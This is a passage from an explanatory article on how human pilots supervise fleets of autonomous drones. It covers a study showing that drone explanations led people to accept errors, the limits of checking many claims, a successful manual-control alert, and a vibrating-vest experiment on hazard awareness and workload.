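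People often accepted the drones' errors. In a video where a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person, five of the seven experts believed it. The online workers got 23 per cent of the questions about that mission right, compared with 62.5 per cent for a mission in which a drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people trust the drones too much. Their evidence is incomplete, because they didn't show anyone the same mission without an explanation. In ten comments about the mistaken drone, people also complained that objects in its video were hard to recognise, so some may have accepted its report because they couldn't see well enough to reject it.

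Opening the video helped less when there was more than one claim to check. With a single event, more than 80 per cent of the online workers looked at the drone's video or wanted to. With two events, only about 20 per cent reported looking at both. Inviting a pilot with ten drones, let alone 96, to check every explanation would therefore provide little protection. The pilot would examine almost nothing beyond the short list at the top of the ranking.

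The clearest success was an alert requesting manual control. When one drone reported that its command to return home had failed, the display showed a blinking controller icon and the words "Needs Manual control". Six of the seven experts understood the fault and would have taken over. However, this is the easiest kind of hazard to communicate because the drone had detected the fault itself.

### Hazard signals by touch

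Delivery pilots and search supervisors take in nearly everything through their eyes, so another possibility is to alert them through touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, published in October 2026, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff watched a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles rushed towards it. A one-second vibration showed the direction each one was coming from. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the other vehicle was approaching from above or below.

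Everyone tried the screens alone, the vest alone, and both together. After each trial they rated how demanding the situation was, how well they understood it and how much attention they had available. The researchers combined the ratings into one awareness score on a scale about 90 points wide. For the drone, the average was 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without the screens. Scores for the car also rose, but from a higher starting point.

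Rated workload stayed about the same. For the drone it was 5.4 with the screens, 5.5 with the vest and 5.8 with both, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase, but it showed no sign of a large one. Only the combination of vest and screens significantly improved people's rated understanding over the screens alone.

These are participants' opinions of their own awareness. They also reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but the results don't include how often they were right. Someone who feels three clear taps may be more confident without being more accurate, and a wrong direction could be worse than none. Accuracy was a realistic concern because sweeping vibrations had confused people in pilot tests when several hazards came at once. The researchers switched to single points, which were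 easier to tell apart.

A tone also sounded at the start of every hazard, with or without the vest, so the experiment tested whether touch helps people locate a danger they already know about, not whether a vibration would draw the attention of a supervisor absorbed in something else. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer. The simulation also had the position of every approaching vehicle, which a real system might not.

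Participants watched only one vehicle at a time. With four drones, a tap from the vest on the left shoulder could mean that something is approaching from the left or that drone 2 needs attention, and the supervisor would have to learn a code to tell them apart. A simpler design would use the vest only to show which drone has a problem and show the direction on the screen. That would need four distinct points on the vest for the search team and ten for a Flytrex pilot, but 40 motors couldn't cover 96 drones unless each motor stood for a group.
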